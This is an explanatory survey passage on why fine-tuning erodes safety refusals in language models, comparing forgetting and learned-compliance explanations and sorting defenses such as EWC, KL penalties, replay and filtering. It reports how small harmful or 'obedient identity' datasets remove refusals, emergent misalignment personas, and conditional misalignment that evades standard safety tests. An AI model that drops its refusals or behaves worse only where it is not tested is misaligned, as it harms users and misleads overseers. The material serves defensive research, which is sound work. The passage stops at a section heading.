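# Defenses against safety loss in fine-tuning, sorted by whether they assume forgetting or learned compliance

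## Two explanations of why fine-tuning weakens safety

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on a smaller dataset, usually to make it better at one job. For example, a hospital might fine-tune a general model on clinical notes. The dataset pairs prompts with the answers the developer wants. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make those answers more probable. It does this by reducing the loss, which is high when the model gives the wanted answers a low probability.

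Most models that people fine-tune have already been trained to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud or weapons. A language model that is helpful and able to refuse harmful requests after this training is called an aligned model. Fine-tuning can undo the refusals, even when the data is harmless. *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) measured how often OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo gave answers of the worst grade to harmful test instructions. Fine-tuning on ten explicitly harmful examples raised the share from 1.8% to 88.8%. One pass over Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions, raised it from 5.5% to 31.8%. Qi and colleagues suggested that in the harmless case the model might be forgetting its alignment, or that there might be an inherent tension between helpfulness and harmlessness. Much of the later debate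 grew out of these two guesses, and it has practical consequences because a method that prevents forgetting doesn't necessarily prevent a model from learning something bad.

Researchers usually measure the damage by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that the model answers harmfully. The main test in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) has 240 harmful requests, so 60 harmful answers would give an ASR of 25%. Research groups judge the answers differently. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado use a classifier trained for the purpose. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) counts every answer without a refusal phrase as harmful, so even a rambling non-answer raises the ASR. The same ASR in two papers may therefore describe quite different models, and comparisons within one paper are more reliable.

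A model that refused every request would have an ASR of zero but would be useless. Careful studies therefore also report over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process. In practice, lowering ASR tends to increase over-refusal. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) found that adding too many safety examples to the fine-tuning data makes models refuse harmless queries.

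Clean data contain no harmful examples, while poisoned data are the same kind of data with a share of harmful examples mixed in. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) calls this share p and studies fine-tuning services, the setting where p matters most. A customer uploads data, and the company that owns the model trains on them and is responsible for the result. The company controls the training procedure but cannot be sure of p. "Clean" describes only the content of the data, and the two explanations dispute, among other points, whether harmless content can still train a model to comply.

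### The two explanations

The forgetting explanation holds that a model loses its safety because training on something else disturbs the weights that safety depended on. On this account, the new data neither encourage nor discourage harmful behavior.

According to the learned-compliance explanation, fine-tuning teaches the model a disposition, such as complying with every request or playing a harmful persona, and the model also shows this disposition on requests that were not in the fine-tuning data.

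The two explanations differ on how easily a model could fit the user's data just as well as the fine-tuned one and still refuse everything it used to refuse. If forgetting is the cause, such a model exists, probably similar to the fine-tuned one, and training missed it only because nothing in the loss rewarded keeping the refusals. If learned compliance is the cause, such a model would have to store the new behavior as a special case ("comply here, refuse everywhere else"), and a general habit of complying may be easier to learn.

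### The case for forgetting

Alssum and colleagues attribute the loss of refusals to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network trained on a second task loses the first. They treat safety as the first task and the user's data as the second. For poisoned data, they write, forgetting is only part of the explanation, because the examples also conflict with what the model learned before. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) goes further and counts emergent misalignment, broad harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, as an instance of catastrophic forgetting.

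A more general version of the argument appeared in 2026. In this version, safety is not mechanically special, because refusing is a learned skill stored in the same weights as arithmetic or French. Each training step uses the gradient of the new task's loss to find the small weight change that reduces that loss fastest. The gradient contains no term for old skills, so a step that helps the new task can damage an old skill that depends on the same weights. Researchers in continual learning, the field that trains one model on many tasks in sequence, call this gradient interference. If it also explains lost refusals, the field's remedies should work for safety with little change. The argument explains much less about harmful behavior that the aligned model never had, because it concerns behavior that disappears.

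Evidence about the order of training fits this explanation. In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on one safety task and one capability task, in both orders, with 2,261 examples of each. The capability tasks were science and common-sense quizzes. The safety tasks were recognizing toxic statements, answering questions without relying on social stereotypes, and replying gracefully when someone objects to an unsafe remark. In all nine pairings, the safety task declined more when it was trained first than the capability task did when it was trained first. In one of the largest gaps, accuracy on the stereotype test fell by 43 points after training on a science quiz, while the quiz lost one point in the reverse order. Other gaps were small, and the graceful-reply task never lost as much as five points.

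Ung and colleagues explain the pattern by curvature. Let Δθ be the movement of the weights during the second task and H the matrix of second derivatives of the first task's loss. The first task ended near a minimum, where the first derivatives vanish, so its loss rises by about ½ΔθᵀHΔθ. This is at most ½ρ(H)‖Δθ‖², where ρ(H) is the curvature in the steepest direction. Two of the three safety tasks ended in markedly sharper minima than the capability tasks, so the same movement of the weights raises their loss more. Across tasks, sharpness correlated closely with forgetting (R² = 0.85). This is limited evidence about lost refusals, because none of the safety tasks involves refusing a harmful request in a chat and two of them are themselves quizzes. Ung and colleagues also suspect that a shared question format protected some of the capability scores.

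Ruellan and Benavides-Prado later took models that already refused harmful requests and trained them on three ordinary tasks (code, German summaries, science questions) in all six possible orders. Across those orders, plain fine-tuning left both a Mistral and a Llama model with a higher ASR than before, and much of the variation depended on which task came last. A defense that looks adequate after one task may therefore look worse after the next.

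### Why quick recovery does not settle the question

In Ung's formula, forgetting requires movement in a steep direction, but the gradients of the two tasks do not have to oppose each other. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety. The ASR rose from 6.2% to 52.7%, compared with 76.2% after fine-tuning on 100 random examples. Choosing low-conflict examples therefore reduced the damage but did not prevent it. This is evidence against any theory in which a few conflicting examples do all the harm, but it is consistent with the curvature version of forgetting.

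Guo and colleagues propose instead that the refusal signal survives inside the model, but a compliance signal overrides it near the output. They decoded the model's intermediate layers into words and found that, after fine-tuning, the scores of refusal words still rose through the late layers, but the scores of compliant openings rose earlier and higher. They also copied the final layer's internal state from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the aligned model's margin in favor of refusing. This is weaker evidence than the number suggests, because replacing the last layer's state is close to replacing the output itself. The behavioral evidence is stronger. Ten safety examples brought the ASR back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 examples, and for one model, just starting each answer with an apology cut the ASR from 59.6% to 2.1%.

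Zheng, Cai and colleagues had already reported a recovery of this kind in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025). Fine-tuning Llama 2 on ten examples that gave it a new, obedient identity lowered its safety score from 100% to 0%, and fine-tuning it on ten refusals then raised the score to about 99%. The researchers concluded that the model had kept its knowledge and lost only the ability to apply it.

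Quick recovery shows that a model can lose its refusals while keeping most of what it needs to refuse. But it barely helps to decide between the two explanations, because a newly learned habit of complying should be about as easy to train away as a disturbed pathway is to repair. The amount of training also matters. When Guo and colleagues raised the number of Alpaca examples from 100 to 5,000, full fine-tuning lowered the same Llama model's score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, from its original 69% to 28%. They attributed the decline at this larger scale to forgetting.

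Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, also reject the simple version of the forgetting explanation, writing that safety loss is "not adequately explained as generic catastrophic forgetting alone." They tracked the region of the model's internal activations that produces refusals and found that, during fine-tuning, harmful prompts activated it less and less while the region itself moved. But they made these measurements with ten harmful training examples, so the result doesn't show whether clean data has the same effect. The result is also compatible with the forgetting explanation in its broad sense, because fine-tuning disturbed an existing structure and their remedy is to hold that structure in place.

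### The case for learned compliance

The learned-compliance explanation is most convincing when the fine-tuning data are harmful. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared models before and after training on narrow sets of wrong or insecure answers. It found internal features that correspond to misaligned personas, above all a "toxic persona", and these features controlled how broadly the model misbehaved. It also found emergent misalignment in models that had never received safety training. This result may be the hardest to explain by forgetting alone, since these models had little safe behavior to forget.

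Researchers disagree about why fine-tuning on harmless data weakens safety. Wang and colleagues argue that when an aligned model wrongly refuses a harmless prompt, training it to answer that prompt teaches the same shift from refusal to compliance that harmful data teach.

Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, takes the opposite view, even for harmful data. He argues that fine-tuning on insecure code erodes a model's alignment and exposes its earlier behavior, rather than teaching it a new character. As evidence, he took a harmful answer from the original experiments and computed its probability under three versions of one Qwen model. The version before alignment and the version trained on insecure code gave it similar probabilities, both much higher than the aligned version did.

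If fine-tuning only made alignment wear off, though, the damaged model should answer each question much as the model did before alignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared the two on 1,414 everyday questions and found an average correlation of about 0.3 between their harmlessness scores. The relationship is real but accounts for only about a tenth of the variation. Another of Giordani's measurements also fits learned compliance at least as well as erosion. He compared training examples with identical insecure code in the answer, where some prompts asked for the code for teaching purposes and others did not. The two kinds of example often produced unrelated or even opposed gradients. Disturbance alone does not obviously explain this, whereas a model that is learning what sort of assistant would give such an answer should respond to whether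 the code was requested for teaching.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that new generalization is entangled with forgetting. The model's internal activations before fine-tuning predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in later scores, and the choice of training data also mattered, so neither alone was enough to explain the scores. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes another mixture, in which the model shifts toward darker characters and its ability to keep characters distinct and coherent breaks down. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) observed the two processes in the same training run, where harmful fine-tuning amplified features for deception and manipulation and suppressed features for safety and for the assistant's identity.

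### How to tell what a defense assumes

Surveys usually sort defenses by when they act. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) separates defenses that harden the model during alignment, those that intervene during fine-tuning and those that repair the model afterward. *Surgery* (2026) uses similar stages, and its middle stage includes both methods that limit drift from the aligned model and methods that filter out harmful data. This grouping helps engineers plan a pipeline, but it puts together methods with opposite assumptions about why fine-tuning weakens safety.

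We can tell whether a defense assumes forgetting or learned compliance by asking what it holds fixed or removes, whether someone must supply old safety data or a description of the harm, and under which explanation it would have nothing to act on.

A filter that deletes harmful examples before training is a defense against learned harm, because it removes data that would teach the model something harmful. Someone has to specify that harm with a list of forbidden topics or a trained classifier. The filter deletes nothing from clean data, so it does not prevent any damage that clean data do.

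Logit distillation, by contrast, is a defense against forgetting, meaning that it protects or restores the aligned model's old behavior regardless of what the new data teach. It trains the model to reproduce the aligned model's output scores on stored prompts, so it needs those prompts and scores but no description of any harm. Once the model's outputs match on the stored prompts, the method has nothing left to correct, whatever the model may have learned to do on other prompts.

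A defense that assumes one explanation can still work when the other applies. For example, a defense against forgetting can also suppress harmful behavior learned in fine-tuning if it is strong enough, and simple algebra shows the drawbacks of making it that strong.

### An illustration with one coordinate

As an illustration that doesn't describe any real network, let the number s measure how much safety a model has lost, from s = 0 for the aligned model to s = 1 for a model that complies with every harmful request.

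Suppose first that the user's loss doesn't depend on s. An unrelated change in the weights has moved s to 0.4, and nothing in the data brings it back. A penalty (m/2)s² for leaving the aligned value of 0 has slope ms, so each training step of size η on this penalty multiplies s by 1 − ηm. With m = 1 and η = 0.1, s falls below 0.05 within twenty steps. Any positive m eventually returns s to 0, though a smaller m takes longer. The penalty doesn't worsen performance on the task, because the task loss doesn't depend on s.

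Suppose instead that the data reward s = 1, through a loss (k/2)(s − 1)². The total slope is k(s − 1) + ms, which is zero at

s = k/(k + m).

With k = m = 1, the model settles at s = 0.5, halfway to full compliance. Raising m to 9 lowers s to 0.1, but no finite penalty brings it to 0. A strong penalty still helps, which is how a defense built for forgetting can work on poisoned data. However, a penalty that isn't specific to safety also limits useful skills. If the data reward a new skill t in the same way, through (k/2)(t − 1)², then m = 9 also keeps t at 0.1, and the model barely learns the customer's task. For this reason, some methods penalize changes to safety-related weights more heavily, which requires knowing which weights those are.

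Defenses against learned harm act on the other term. A perfect filter sets k to 0 by deleting the examples that reward s = 1. Preventative steering keeps those examples but uses a persona vector, a direction in the model's internal activations that tracks a character trait such as malice. Adding this vector to the activations during training means the weights need not learn the trait. In the illustration, the vector contributes 1, so the loss becomes (k/2)(s + 1 − 1)², which is already zero at s = 0. When the developer removes the vector after training, s is still 0. On clean data, k is already 0, so neither the filter nor the vector changes anything, and an s that has drifted to 0.4 stays there.

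Replay, which mixes stored safety examples into the fine-tuning data, looks at first like one more penalty. If the same s governs the model's behavior on every prompt, replay adds a term (r/2)s² and s comes to rest at k/(k + r), as before. But a model may be able to tell replayed prompts from the user's prompts. Write s_u for its behavior on prompts like the user's and s_r for its behavior on prompts like the replayed ones. The loss is now

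(k/2)(s_u − 1)² + (r/2)s_r²,

and the model can bring both terms to zero at once, with s_r = 0 and s_u = 1. It refuses on everything that resembles the stored examples and complies on everything that resembles the user's data. Making r larger does not help.

Real models presumably fall between these extremes, since behavior in one context leaks into another. We can represent this leakage with a third term, (q/2)(s_u − s_r)². With k = r = q = 1, the solution is s_u = 2/3 and s_r = 1/3, so a safety test built from prompts like the replayed ones would measure half the harm present on prompts like the user's data.

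Something close to this happens in practice. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation. On standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the mix was insecure code. But when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, as in a coding task, a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. They call this conditional misalignment, meaning emergent misalignment that appears only when a prompt resembles the training data or training prompts. Their harmless data contained no stored refusals, so the experiment resembles replay but does not test it directly. Training on refusals might affect behavior in the user's contexts more than training on friendly chat does. Still, a good result on standard questions cannot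 rule out harm in the contexts where the model learned the harmful data.

### Where each defense falls

Some defenses fit both explanations. Supervised replay, which trains the model on supplied refusals, refreshes old behavior that has faded and also competes directly with harmful examples in the same batch. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado distinguish it from logit distillation because the supplied answers can make a model safer than it was before fine-tuning, while distillation mainly retains what the aligned model did, including its mistakes. A short round of safety training after fine-tuning also fits both explanations, for the same reason that quick recovery does not show which explanation is correct.

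Methods that harden the model in advance also fall between the two explanations. Vaccine, for example, trains the aligned model under small artificial disturbances so that later fine-tuning shifts it less. It was designed to counter harmful data, but it resists disturbance from any source.

A placement under "forgetting" or "learned harm" in the table records what a defense assumes. It says nothing about how well the defense works.

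| Defense | What it holds fixed or removes | What someone must give it | When it has nothing to act on | Assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on distance from the aligned weights | Holds weights near their old values | The aligned weights; safety data too, if it ranks weights by importance | The weights have not moved | Forgetting |
| Penalty on drift in internal activations | Holds old activations, or the region that produces refusals | The aligned model; for the refusal region, also sample prompts that locate it | The protected activations have not shifted | Forgetting |
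| Logit distillation | Holds output scores on stored prompts | Stored prompts and the aligned model's scores | Scores on the stored prompts still match | Forgetting |
| Gradient projection | Removes the part of each update that would raise the loss on safety examples | Stored safety examples | The update would not raise that loss | Forgetting |
| Freezing layers or safety-related weights | Holds the chosen weights | A choice of weights, sometimes based on safety data | Training would have left those weights alone | Forgetting |
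| Merging with the aligned model afterward | Restores part of the old weights | Both sets of weights | The two sets hardly differ | Forgetting |
| Supervised replay | Adds refusals to the training data | Harmful prompts with refusals | The model already gives those answers to those prompts | Fits both |
| Safety training after fine-tuning | Retrains refusals | Harmful prompts with refusals | The model already gives those answers to those prompts | Fits both |
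| Hardening before fine-tuning | Makes the model less sensitive to later changes | Control over the alignment stage | Later training barely disturbs the model | Fits both |
| Filtering or down-weighting examples | Removes harmful examples or shrinks their influence | A description of the harm, or a classifier | The data are clean | Learned harm |
| Preventative steering | Removes the pressure to learn a trait | A persona vector for that trait | The data do not push toward the trait | Learned harm |
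| Inoculation prompting (an added instruction in the training prompts asks for the unwanted behavior) | Keeps the behavior from becoming the model's default | A description of the behavior | The data do not contain the behavior | Learned harm |

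## Penalties for moving away from the aligned model

If fine-tuning damages safety by moving weights that safety depended on, an obvious remedy is for the developer to add a penalty for that movement to the user's loss, as in the one-coordinate example. These methods differ in whether they measure changes in weights, outputs or internal activations, and in which inputs they use to measure them. The choice of inputs gets less attention, but it determines how directly a penalty protects refusals.

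### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced the best-known penalty on weights, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They wanted one network to learn several digit-recognition tasks, or several Atari games, in sequence. Large networks have many weight settings that perform equally well, so a good solution to the new task probably exists near the old one. EWC penalizes moving each weight away from its old value, with a larger penalty for weights that matter more to the old task.

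To protect safety, the developer first runs the aligned model on safety examples, such as harmful requests paired with refusals, and records how the loss on each example responds to each weight θ_i. The stiffness of the spring is the average squared gradient,

F_i = E_safe[(∂L/∂θ_i)²].

These numbers form the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. *Act on What You See* (2026) uses the same formula to preserve a navigation robot's learned social behavior while it learns to brake before collisions. Squaring the gradients matters because an aligned model is near a minimum of the safety loss, where the gradients of different examples cancel. If a weight has gradient 3 on one refusal and −3 on another, it clearly affects both, but its average gradient is 0, while its average squared gradient is 9.

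Fine-tuning then minimizes the user's loss plus the springs. In the version that Alssum and colleagues adapted to safety, the total is

L(θ) = L_user(θ) + (λ/2) Σ_i F_i (θ_i − θ_i^safe)²,

where θ_i^safe is the weight's value in the aligned model and λ sets the overall price. Once the developer has the F_i, training needs no more safety data.

Suppose λ = 1 and fine-tuning moves two weights, one with F = 10 and one with F = 0.1, by 0.2 each. The penalty is ½ × 10 × 0.04 = 0.2 for the first and ½ × 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.002 for the second. The second weight would have to move by 2, ten times as far, to incur the same penalty as the first. Fine-tuning can therefore change the second weight almost freely, but it will change the first only if that substantially lowers the loss on the user's task.

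The method depends on giving weights unequal stiffness. When Kirkpatrick and colleagues gave every weight the same stiffness, the network retained more of the old digit task but could not learn the new one properly. Setting each weight's stiffness by F_i allowed it to do both. A 2025 replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues, also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, again found much less forgetting on image tasks, with slightly slower learning of new ones. Equal stiffness also works poorly in language models. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Llama 2 chat model on Dolly, a public set of about 15,000 instructions with answers. A uniform penalty lowered the ASR only from 15.96% to 14.42%, and also lowered the score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of general helpfulness, from 4.46 to 3.81.

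There is a mathematical reason to use F as the price. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, measure safety loss by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the aligned and the fine-tuned model's answers to safety prompts. KL divergence compares two probability distributions and is zero only when they are the same. For example, if the aligned model refuses a request 90% of the time and the fine-tuned one 50% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. For a small movement Δθ of the weights, the divergence is approximately

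½ Δθᵀ F Δθ,

with F now the whole Fisher matrix. This is the curvature formula that Ung and colleagues used to explain forgetting. EWC charges the same amount except that it keeps only the diagonal of F, since the full matrix for a model with billions of weights is far too large to store.

Omitting the off-diagonal entries can make EWC penalize harmful changes too little and harmless ones too much. Suppose two weights each have F = 1 and the entry that links them is 0.9. If both weights move by 0.2 in the same direction, the true loss is 0.076, but the diagonal approximation gives 0.04. If they move in opposite directions, the true loss is only 0.004, but the approximation still gives 0.04.

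Springer and colleagues point out that F also becomes outdated during training, because both the size and the orientation of the sensitive directions change as the weights move. An estimate from the start of training therefore describes only a small neighborhood of the aligned model. To test how well such an estimate predicts damage, they used a compressed version of the full matrix to compute a score close to the EWC penalty for models fine-tuned on seven datasets. When training changed all the weights, most of the datasets that did serious damage scored higher than the harmless ones. Under LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, the score did not clearly track harm.

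Alssum and colleagues used LoRA, which may partly explain why EWC gave them uneven results on clean data. With EWC, the ASR was 44.8% after training on math problems, against 66.0% without a defense. After training on Python code, it was 8.7%, against 46.4%, but the share of programming problems the model solved also fell from 20.7% to 8.5%.

### Penalties on outputs and activations

Since the aim is to preserve behavior, a developer can also skip the weights and penalize changes in what the model computes. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared two such penalties with other defenses. The first adds the KL divergence itself:

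L = L_user(θ) + λ D_KL(θ, θ_0),

where θ_0 is the aligned model. Both models process the same training example, and the penalty grows as their probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word) diverge. With LoRA this costs little memory, because switching off the added matrices turns the fine-tuned model back into the aligned one.

The second, a feature-distance penalty called LDIFS, compares internal activations:

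L = L_user(θ) + λ ‖x_θ − x_θ0‖².

Here x_θ is a long vector that joins the model's activations at every fifth layer and at every token of the example.

Learning without forgetting, a method from image recognition, originally trained a network to reproduce its own earlier predictions on the new task's inputs. Alssum and colleagues' version matches the last hidden state h, the vector from which the model computes its output scores:

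L = L_user(θ) + β E_user[‖h_θ(x) − h_safe(x)‖²].

On clean math data it did far better than EWC, with an attack success rate of 2.7%, but math accuracy fell from 24.8% to 20.4%. Alssum and colleagues attribute its steadier results to flexibility, because it lets the weights change as long as the hidden states stay similar.

*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that constraining only weights or only activations is not enough, and constrains both together. This is plausible because small changes to many weights can add up to a large change in activations, and a model can keep its activations the same on one set of prompts while changing them on another.

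### The first few tokens

An observation about where refusals happen led to a more selective penalty. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that Llama 2 7B Chat began its answers to 96.1% of harmful test instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they started the answers of the version without safety training with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of instructions it answered harmfully fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. Fine-tuning the chat model on 100 harmful examples changed the first few tokens most, and six training steps raised the ASR from 1.5% to 87.9%.

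They therefore replaced the usual loss with one that restrains the opening of each answer:

−Σ_t (2/β_t) log σ(β_t log[π_θ(y_t)/π_aligned(y_t)]).

Here π(y_t) is the probability a model gives to token t of the user's answer, given everything before it, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The effect is easier to see in the gradient. Each token's ordinary gradient is multiplied by

w_t = 2/(1 + r_t^β_t),

where r_t is the factor by which fine-tuning has raised that token's probability. At the start r_t = 1 and w_t = 1, so training proceeds as usual. The researchers set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token is ten times as probable as before, its gradient shrinks to 48% of normal in the first position, 2% in the next four and 89% later on.

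This constraint slows the change in a token's probability but never pulls the probability back. If each ordinary step would raise the logarithm of the probability by the same amount, the first tenfold rise at β = 2 takes about 11 times as long as usual, and the next takes more than 1,000 times as long. In practice, this nearly stops the change, though a long enough training run could still overcome the constraint.

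After fine-tuning on clean dialogue summaries, the ASR was 3.2% with the constraint and 23.4% with the ordinary loss, while summary quality was nearly the same (50.1 and 51.7). Fine-tuning on clean math problems did little damage to safety even with the ordinary loss, and the constraint reduced accuracy from 41.7% to 37.4%. The constraint also greatly reduced the ASR after training on openly harmful examples.

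Later work still constrains a few important tokens. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applies the constraint to what it calls safety tokens. Guo and colleagues found that starting each answer with an apology restored most refusals, which also supports the emphasis on openings. But constraining the opening tokens does not help when a harmful answer opens much as the aligned model's would, as with bad medical advice given in an ordinary tone.

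### Which inputs each penalty uses

| Penalty | What it holds near the aligned model | Inputs on which the developer computes it |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform penalty on weights | All weights equally | None |
| EWC | Weights, in proportion to F_i | Safety examples, once, before fine-tuning |
| KL penalty | Output probabilities | The user's examples |
| Learning without forgetting | Last hidden state | The user's prompts |
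| LDIFS | Activations at selected layers | The user's examples |
| First-token constraint | Probabilities of the opening tokens | The user's examples |

Only EWC uses safety examples. The four methods below it in the table compare the aligned and fine-tuned models on the user's own data, but the behavior they are meant to protect is how the model responds to harmful requests. Springer and colleagues note that safety loss depends on how far the models diverge on safety prompts, which may look nothing like the fine-tuning data.

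Suppose the user's data are math problems. The aligned model and a model that complies with every request would both answer them, possibly with identical outputs. The KL penalty would then be zero for both and would not favor the safer one. A penalty on activations is stricter, because two models can give the same answer through different internal computations, but it still compares the models only on math problems. When these methods preserve refusals on clean data, they do it indirectly, by discouraging large changes to a network whose refusals and math skills share weights, which works if forgetting is the cause of the safety loss.

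A KL penalty protects refusals more directly when the fine-tuning data are poisoned. The training prompts then include harmful requests that the aligned model would have refused, so the penalty discourages compliance on those same prompts. It may therefore act more strongly to preserve refusals than it does with clean data, but the user's loss now pushes the model toward compliance.

### How much depends on the training settings

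Some of the safety loss from fine-tuning on clean data may be preventable without a penalty. Kim and colleagues measured the 15.96% ASR using settings from earlier studies. They then varied the learning rate (the size of each training step), the number of examples per step and the length of training. Smaller, smoother steps were safer, and the best combination lowered the ASR to 4.62% while raising the MT-Bench score from 4.46 to 4.89.

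They also kept a running average of the weights during training,

θ_avg ← η θ_avg + (1 − η) θ_t,

and used the average as the final model. This lowered the ASR further, to 2.70%, with an MT-Bench score of 4.33. On Alpaca the ASR went from 18.46% to 8.08% with better settings and 3.08% with averaging. None of this required safety data.

These results favor forgetting as the main cause of safety loss with such data. Every run used the same Dolly examples, so if they taught a general habit of complying, any model that learned at least as much from them should have picked it up. Instead, gentler training produced a model that was about as useful and refused far more often. Such a model should exist nearby if fine-tuning merely disturbed safety. Kim and colleagues also found evidence for forgetting without using any training data. They added random noise, which can't teach a model to comply, to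 the aligned model's weights. At one noise level, the refusals had disappeared while helpfulness was declining only slowly.

The case for forgetting is weaker than it appears from the headline numbers, though, because a smaller step size also limits how much harmful behavior a model learns. In the study, ten training examples that present the model as an absolutely obedient agent raised the attack success rate (ASR) to 45.77%, and better settings reduced it to 0%. Those examples are designed to teach obedience, so a defense that works on them can't be evidence that the model was only forgetting.

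The choice of data also mattered, which disturbance alone does not predict. Training on 15,000 examples from ORCA left the ASR at 0%, unlike training on Dolly, another instruction dataset of about the same size. Kim and colleagues found that ORCA resembles safety data more closely than Dolly does, but the similarity was so low (0.013 on a scale where 1 means identical structure) that they doubted it could explain the result.

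Better settings did not work equally well for every model. They lowered the attack success rate from 63.46% to 13.27% for a Qwen model and from 49.04% to 18.27% for a Phi model. For Llama, they also reduced the share of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that the model answered from 80.48% to 74.76%, so some of the improvement may be over-refusal. Weight averaging avoided most of this drop, but its success is hard to explain from the formula. After t updates, the starting weights' share in the average is η^t. With η = 0.25, which gave the best balance in Kim and colleagues' tests, that share is about one part in a million after ten updates, far too little to preserve the aligned model in the way they propose.

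### A hard limit in place of a price

However well a developer chooses a penalty, it gives no assurance about where the weights will end up. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, set a boundary instead. The developer picks a measurable property φ, such as the error rate on an earlier task, and a limit δ. An algorithm then searches for a region T around the current weights in which every possible model satisfies

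E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ.

In practice, T is a box that gives each weight an allowed interval. The algorithm passes these intervals through the network layer by layer to compute a worst-case output that covers every model in the box. It enlarges the box while trying to keep the worst case within the limit, then checks the final box separately. After any later fine-tuning, the developer moves each weight that has left its interval back to the nearest endpoint.

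The guarantee holds for every new dataset, including a malicious one, and for every training method. It is statistical because the developer can check φ only on a sample. For an error rate measured on N examples, the worst case in the sample must be below δ by a margin of at least √(log(1/α)/2N), where α is the accepted chance of the guarantee being wrong. With 1,000 examples and α = 5%, the margin is about 3.9 percentage points.

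The guarantee covers only the chosen property, averaged over data like the earlier task's. The experiments measured classification accuracy in a small digit-recognition network, the last layer of an image classifier, and single-layer classifiers for hate speech and sentiment that used fixed text representations from language models. None of these is a chat model that refuses requests. Scaling up is difficult because the worst-case bounds loosen with every layer, until they allow almost no change to the early layers of a deep network. Even a certified refusal rate on one collection of harmful requests would not prevent a model from acquiring a malicious persona that shows up in other conversations.

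### When the data can pay

With a boundary, it doesn't matter how much the data reward a forbidden change. With a penalty it does, and this leads to a predictable failure. The one-coordinate example showed a model settling partway between refusal and compliance. To see how the share of harmful examples enters, suppose instead that the change is all or nothing. Compliance lowers the loss on each harmful example by G, and a share p of the data is harmful, so the average gain is pG. If the change costs λC, training makes it whenever

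pG > λC.

Suppose the change is the earlier movement of the stiff weight, so that C = 0.2, and G = 3. At λ = 1, the penalty prevents the change as long as less than 6.7% of the data is harmful. Doubling λ raises this threshold to 13.3%, but it can also block legitimate skills. If a skill needs a movement with the same penalty and lowers the average loss by 0.3, learning it reduces the total loss at λ = 1, where the penalty is 0.2, but not at λ = 2, where the penalty is 0.4. In general, a skill with gain g and penalty λc is learned only if λ < g/c, while safety requires λ > pG/C. If the harmful behavior lowers the average loss more per unit of change than the skill does, no λ achieves both.

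Real penalties may fail less abruptly than this, but hidden-state matching failed almost as abruptly in Alssum and colleagues' tests. Its attack success rate rose from 2.7% to 55.6% when the harmful share of the data increased from 10% to 20%.

EWC can sometimes avoid this dilemma because it penalizes changes to some weights less than others. If the skill can use the weight with F = 0.1, the same movement adds a penalty of only 0.004, even at λ = 2. But harmful behavior can use lightly penalized weights too. F_i measures how much a weight matters to the stored safety examples. If these are all refusals, a persona that gives reckless financial advice may depend mostly on weights with low F_i.

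A KL penalty discourages harmful and harmless changes alike. Kaczér and colleagues call it "agnostic to the type of behavior change". In their tests it reduced emergent misalignment but also stopped a model from learning arithmetic with redefined symbols. The protection also lasts only while the penalty is applied. Kaczér and colleagues cite earlier work in which a little further training without the penalty was enough for misalignment to spread.

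## Replaying safety examples during fine-tuning

Most of the penalties described so far compare the aligned and fine-tuned models on the user's own data, which may contain nothing like a harmful request. Replay avoids this problem by mixing in a small store of safety prompts, called a buffer, so the model still trains on requests it should refuse while it learns the user's task.

The developer can use safety prompts for supervised replay, which trains the model on written answers, or for logit distillation, which trains it to match the aligned model's scores for each possible next token. Only supervised replay can teach safe behavior to a model that never had any.

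### Where the two methods come from

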